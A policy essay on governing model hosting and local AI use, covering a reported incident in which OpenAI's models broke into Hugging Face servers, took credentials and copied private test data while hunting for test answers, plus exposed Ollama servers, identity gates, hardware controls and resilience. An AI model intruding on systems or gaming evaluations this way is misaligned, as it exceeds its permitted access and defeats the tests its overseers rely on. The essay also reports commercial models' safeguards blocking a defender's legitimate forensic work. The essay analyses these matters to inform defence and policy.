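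OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during the intrusion, the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset, but none of these actions improved their scores.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before learning whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and said the company had verified its published software. As a precaution, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs. OpenAI disclosed its involvement five days later.

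Hugging Face also had a smaller breach in 2024. The company revoked access tokens because an intruder may have obtained secrets belonging to users of Spaces (Gülen, 2024).

OpenAI's models were looking for test answers, but an intruder with similar abilities could try to replace a popular model with a backdoored version. gpt-oss-120b once had roughly 3 million downloads a month. At that rate, a backdoored version uploaded on Friday night and not noticed until Monday could be downloaded about 200,000 times.

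Nvidia could spend more on security than Hugging Face can, which would reduce the danger but not remove it. OpenAI is also far richer than Hugging Face, and its own models still gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Combining more layers would also increase the damage from a successful attack. If the site, the cloud and users' laptops all relied on one list of approved models, an intruder who changed the list could get a dangerous model accepted everywhere or block a safe one.

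Accidents can have similar effects. In November 2020, a fault at the Apple service that checks developers' certificates made programs on many Macs slow to open or unable to open. A hospital that relied on a local model would want it to keep working if the platform's checking service failed.

Signatures offer some protection if the original publisher keeps the secret key. An intruder at Hugging Face could then replace a file but could not produce a valid signature for it, so users' software would reject the altered copy. If the platform held all the keys, the intruder might steal those too.

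Hugging Face's response to the break-in also revealed a weakness of uniform safety rules. To reconstruct the attack, the company needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. If every platform had enforced the same strict rule and Hugging Face had been unable to get such a model, its investigation would have been slower. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

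### Conditions for giving a platform this role

Most of these problems would be smaller if a platform enforced rules that it had not written alone and that outsiders could check. For example, the Justice Department could ask a court to make Nvidia's promises binding as a condition of the purchase. If the promise to support every model builder were worded too broadly, the maker of a dangerous model could use it to contest a removal. A better condition would require Nvidia to treat models with similar abilities and safeguards alike, whoever made them.

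The EU's Digital Markets Act offers useful precedents. It bars large platforms that the European Commission designates from ranking their own products above competitors' or using business customers' private data to compete with them. Nvidia would have to follow those rules only if the Commission designated one of its services. A similar duty could stop Nvidia from passing information from safety reviews to the staff who develop its own models.

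Developers also need a way to appeal. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, most online platforms must let users challenge a removal, first through the company and then before an independent body. If public interest in a model fades within six weeks, a three-month appeal is of little use. The platform could keep the model's page visible while blocking downloads, and decide ordinary appeals within a week.

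The same Act requires yearly outside audits of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has about 18 million users worldwide, so it may fall below this threshold, although visitors without accounts also count. An auditor could compare how the platform treats its own models with how it treats other people's. Suppose Nvidia approved 196 of 200 of its own models within a week, but only 150 of 200 competitors' models with similar test results. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and Nvidia would have to explain it. The auditor should also sample models that the platform left online, since a company that profits from open models may be too lenient.

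Shared standards would reduce costs for small developers, who would have to pay for testing only once if Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia accepted the same safety card and test results. Academics, small developers and security researchers should help write the standard, because large companies would otherwise tend to choose requirements they already meet. The companies could share tests but still make their own decisions about each model, so a developer wrongly rejected by one could try another.

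Defenders would need to arrange exceptions in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security work only after the break-in. A hospital under attack can't wait for a platform to check its identity, so the platform should approve hospitals, security companies and other likely defenders before they need help.

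## Models that no intermediary sees

Once the Welsh clinic has Tern's weights, it no longer needs a website, a cloud company or an app store. It can train its adapter on a server in its own building, disconnected from the internet. A criminal who downloaded a model last year can work the same way. The harm such a person can do depends largely on the size of the model they can run.

### What runs on whose machine

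Memory is the main limit, because a graphics card has to hold the model's weights, the conversation so far and some working data. The first three rows of the table follow a buyer's guide, *How much VRAM do you need for a local LLM?* (Popular AI, 2026).

| Model | Memory needed | Typical machine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 8 billion parameters, compressed | 8 to 12 GB | Budget graphics card |
| 27 to 32 billion, 4 bits per weight | 24 GB, or 32 GB for long documents | High-end gaming card |
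| 70 billion, compressed | Often 64 GB or more | Workstation or several gaming cards |
| 753 billion (GLM-5.2), 8 bits per weight | More than 753 GB | Eight data-centre processors |

The gaming card can be several years old. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, runs at 4 bits per weight on an RTX 3090, which Nvidia launched in 2020, according to Popular AI's *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (2026). The same card could probably fine-tune the model too, since training an adapter would take about 16 GB of memory, an estimate scaled down from Unsloth's figure for a 405-billion-parameter model.

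GLM-5.2 is much harder to run. Its weights take up 1.51 TB (Newkirk, 2026, *GLM-5.2*), or half that at 8 bits each. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that someone could run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 processors "in a warehouse somewhere". Together these have about 1,130 GB of memory, enough for the 8-bit version, and would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

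Those resources may not have to be very large. Renting eight processors at $3 an hour each costs less than $600 a day. The attacker would then be relying on a hosting provider again, but a provider that rents out bare machines sees little beyond billing information.

A very large model can also run at home, but more slowly. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes how Axel Labs ran a 748-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on one gaming graphics card. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only a small part of its weights for each word fragment. The rest can stay in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than a graphics card's but slower. If each fragment required 20 GB of weights from memory that delivers 200 GB a second, the model would write 10 fragments a second, and a long hacking task of a million fragments would take 28 hours. A patient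 attacker might accept that speed, though it is too slow for a company with many users.

Someone with a gaming graphics card can therefore already run a model that writes scam messages, converses with many fraud victims at once, or helps with simple malware. GLM-5.2 could build attacks on a web browser to some extent, but most people would still have to rent machines to run a model capable of this at a useful speed.

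This will change as small models improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that the best model that could run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. If the same lag applied to hacking, a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would run on a gaming card by April 2027. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks, so it may well take longer.

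### How large the hidden part is

Outside testers can't see the private models on Hugging Face, but the company stores the files and could scan them. When the site passed one million public models, its chief executive said it hosted nearly as many private ones, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast*. If that ratio still held, it would now host about three million private models.

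Models on people's own machines are harder to count, and the best evidence comes from owners who expose theirs to the internet by mistake. Ollama, a popular free program for running models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it is on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet without a password. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these, 56% were on internet and telephone companies' networks, which include home connections.

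A later scan by the security company Rapid7 found far fewer open Ollama servers, counting 7,675 on 10 November 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). The difference is probably due more to method than to any decline. Rapid7 scanned on one day, whereas SentinelLABS collected observations over 293 days. In that time, 36% of its servers appeared only once, and about 23,000 persistent ones produced most of the observations. Exposed AI systems of all kinds increased by 63% in nine months, according to Censys figures in Pogorelec (2026), *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*.

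Neither count measures ordinary local use, because a correctly configured server doesn't show up in a scan. SentinelLABS's figure would imply 1.75 million servers in all if one owner in ten had exposed their server to the internet by mistake, and 17.5 million if one in a hundred had. Nobody knows the true fraction. The study may also have counted some machines more than once, because home internet addresses change.

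Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size in SentinelLABS's data, and 72% of the compression formats it saw used 4 bits per weight. Most of these models are far weaker than GLM-5.2, but nearly half of the servers advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or calling other software. At least 201 servers, or about one in 870, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore safety rules. The researchers could see only some servers' instructions and could not tell from them whether someone had changed the weights.

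The model names are unreliable. Rapid7 found 1,190 servers that listed GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all closed models, and suspects that these were small models under false names. 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud, so some use that looks local passes through a hosting provider.

### Misuse that researchers have seen

Open servers also let attackers use powerful hardware without buying or renting it. Rapid7 found signs of access by strangers, such as models loaded from unknown addresses, on 54.8% of the servers in its scan.

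Researchers have set up decoy servers to see what strangers try to use them for. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, describes 14 decoys that received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses in four weeks. Most requests just checked which models and software versions were there. Only about 6% of the addresses, roughly 680, sent requests for a model to write something. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoys to power hacking, two of them with software that searches for weaknesses automatically. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, also reports attackers building hacking agents with stolen AI computing power.

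These cases show that criminals use other people's machines, but they don't show how many criminals use their own. A decoy can't catch someone who runs a model on an offline laptop. Researchers occasionally see more when a criminal is careless. ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* describes how the security company CloudSEK found the working files of a member of a ransomware group. The criminal had used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, for parts of the job and kept notes so that each new AI session could continue from the last.

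### When a gate moves people instead of stopping them

Saxe argues that before GLM-5.2, hackers who wanted a capable AI agent had to use a company's service, which kept logs that could expose their methods and targets. Running an open model privately removes that risk. Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords, so buyers would not need the hardware or skill to run one themselves.

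Stricter rules at legitimate companies could push more people towards these alternatives. Governments have seen similar leakage with export controls, which have been far less effective for software and data than for physical goods, according to Sherman (2026) in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a host runs a capable open model for 100,000 customers, including 1,000 casual would-be misusers and 100 determined ones. The host's filters stop 40% of each group, and the rest succeed. The host then starts checking customers' identities. Some would-be misusers give up, some move to a private machine, and the filters still stop 40% of those who stay.

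| | Casual | Determined |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed before the identity check | 600 | 60 |
| Give up because of the check | 600 | 10 |
| Move to a private machine | 200 | 70 |
| Stay with the host | 200 | 20 |
| Succeed after the check, if everyone who moves succeeds | 320 | 82 |
| Caught by the host before the check | 400 | 40 |
| Caught by the host after the check | 80 | 8 |

The check reduces successful misuse from 660 cases to 402, but more of the determined people succeed. If a casual case does $1,000 of damage and a determined one $100,000, the check prevents $280,000 of damage from casual cases but adds $2.2 million from determined ones. The host also catches 88 people instead of 440, so it learns less about how people misuse its model and has less evidence to give the police. If 2% of honest customers can't or won't prove who they are, nearly 2,000 lose the service.

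The result depends heavily on what people can do after they move to their own machines. If those machines could run only a weaker model, so that only 30% of those who moved succeeded, 33 determined people would succeed instead of 82. The check would then have reduced both kinds of misuse.

In general, let d be the share of misusers who give up and m the share who move. Let v be the host's chance of stopping a misuser who stays, and q the chance that someone who moves succeeds. The check reduces the share of misusers who succeed by

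d(1 − v) + m(1 − v − q)

The first term is the benefit from people who give up, and it is never negative. The second is negative when q is greater than 1 − v, that is, when people are more likely to succeed on their own machine than under the host's supervision. A gate is therefore most useful for models too large to run at home. For a 27-billion-parameter model that works equally well on a gaming card, q is close to 1, and a strict check at the host mainly moves determined users to their own machines. Good filters make this worse, because driving misusers away does more harm when the host would have caught most of them.

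Even a gate that people can bypass may stop someone acting on impulse. It can also delay attackers, giving software makers time to fix their products beyond the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones at hacking. But a gate gains little time once the weights have spread widely.

Some honest users can't accept any supervision. Mattheij (2026), in *Local Inference with LLMs*, describes a business that assesses companies for investors under strict confidentiality agreements. It wanted AI to proofread its reports, but sending them to an AI company would have broken those agreements, so it runs a model on its own equipment. A rule that made open models hard to download would affect this business, while identity checks at cloud companies would not.

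### The user's own liability

The law still applies to people who use a model that no intermediary sees. Fraud and unauthorised access to computers are crimes whatever software the criminal used. Britain's new offence concerning tools for generating child abuse images also covers possession, so police who find such a model on a seized laptop don't have to prove that the laptop's owner uploaded it.

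Punishment may not deter people who are hard to catch. Suppose a fraud earns $50,000 and the punishment is as bad for the criminal as losing $1 million. With a 2% chance of conviction, the expected punishment is $20,000, so the fraud still pays. The chance would have to exceed 5% to deter someone who reasoned this way. A local model makes conviction less likely because no company has logs of what the criminal asked it.

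An internet address may also lead the police to the wrong person. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can send traffic through open servers in people's homes, so it seems to come from an ordinary household. The researchers could not classify the kind of network for 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method.

Civil liability works better against the clinic, which can be located and probably has insurance. A patient harmed by a wrong dose could sue it for negligence, but would need to know what the model's output was. Regulators could require professionals who use local models in risky work to keep their own logs, which would stay on site unless a court or inspector asked for them.

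The clinic is also responsible for securing its server. If it accidentally exposed Ollama to the internet and strangers accessed patients' records, it would normally have to notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach.

### Controls built into hardware

Another option is to govern the chips. Ansari cites the researcher Gomes, who argues that restricting open weights without governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. One proposed control is a chip that stops working unless its owner regularly renews a licence. Another would limit how many chips people can connect, so that gaming cards could not replace a data centre. A chip could also report its approximate location, which would help detect smuggling.

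These controls suit large data centres better than homes. A government could plausibly keep a register of eight-processor servers, because few individuals own one. Limiting connections between gaming cards would not affect a 27-billion-parameter model that fits on a single card. Axel Labs' experiment suggests that even for a very large model, ordinary memory can partly replace extra cards.

A chip also can't detect what its calculations are for. It multiplies large tables of numbers whether the model is translating a Welsh consultation note or writing ransomware. It could block files on a list of banned models, but changing a single weight would prevent an exact match. To recognise harmful use, something in the computer would have to read the user's prompts and the model's answers. It would then have to block the harmful ones or report them to someone.

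That would be a far greater intrusion than monitoring by a cloud company. It would put surveillance in millions of homes to find a small number of criminals, and would remove the main reason the clinic and Mattheij's business run models themselves. Anyone who broke into the reporting system could read what the clinic and the business had tried to keep private. The system would also take years to have much effect, since the cards people already own would keep working without it. A licence or location check on data-centre chips intrudes much less on privacy, because it need not reveal what anyone is asking a model.

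### Protection where the harm would occur

A local model can't cause most kinds of serious harm by itself. A hacker still has to break into a network, and someone who wants to make a virus still needs materials and a laboratory. Defences at those points work whether the attacker used a private model, a hosted one or none.

In the ransomware case, every break-in that CloudSEK could confirm began with leaked remote-access credentials, default passwords or software without the latest fixes. The accounts with leaked credentials had no second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. The victims could have blocked these routes without knowing anything about the attacker's AI.

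To guard against biological weapons, companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms, and check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats this screening as one part of a system that also includes monitoring for outbreaks, tracing attacks to their source and preparing a medical response.

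A DNA supplier is a more effective gatekeeper than a website that hosts models, because nobody can copy its product by downloading a file. But a customer could split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers or use one that doesn't screen. An unfamiliar sequence might also resemble nothing on the list that suppliers screen against. Scientists recently used AI to produce new viruses, and *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) calls for several layers of defence before this ability becomes more advanced. If screening stopped 80% of attempts and two later layers could each stop half, 5% would get through, provided the layers failed independently. But an attacker skilled enough to evade one layer may well be able to evade the others.

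### The case for resilience, and whether defenders are fast enough

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that this kind of protection should be central to AI policy. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They favour a broad set of defences that includes aligning models, and call resilience the most neglected. Two of them had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is a "normal" technology in the same sense as other transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet.

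If weights will keep spreading, strengthening society's defences is the most convincing answer to hidden models, because it doesn't require anyone to find them. This work is also starting to attract funding. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*. An AI developer that pays for defences should still test its own models, since defences are most useful when defenders know what to expect.

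The main objection is that defenders may be too slow. Rapid7 found that attackers take three days on average to start exploiting serious software flaws. If a hospital installs fixes once a month, new flaws stay open for 15 days on average, and nine in ten stay open for longer than three days. AI could make attackers faster still. Kapoor and colleagues themselves argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves. This limits how fast AI can do good or harm, but it also slows hospitals that need to replace old equipment, while a small criminal group can get new tools without going through a procurement department.

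Rapid7 also reports that people still run most of the attacks it tracks and that criminals are adopting AI agents more slowly than the technology allows. Saxe thinks defenders can win if they adopt AI first, and says they have been fixing the flaws AI finds much faster than attackers have exploited new ones. On this view, governments should worry less about keeping the best models from attackers and more about getting them to security teams. That advice is sound for large software companies, which can test and distribute a fix within days, but it is less help to a small clinic that has nobody to install the fix.

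Biological defences are slower than software defences. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, so preventing a biological attack matters more.

Nobody can block some harms once a model has produced the output. If a man uses a local model to make fake nude images of a colleague and shows them to people at work, there is no software flaw to fix and no order for a supplier to screen. She can complain to her employer or the police only after she finds out.
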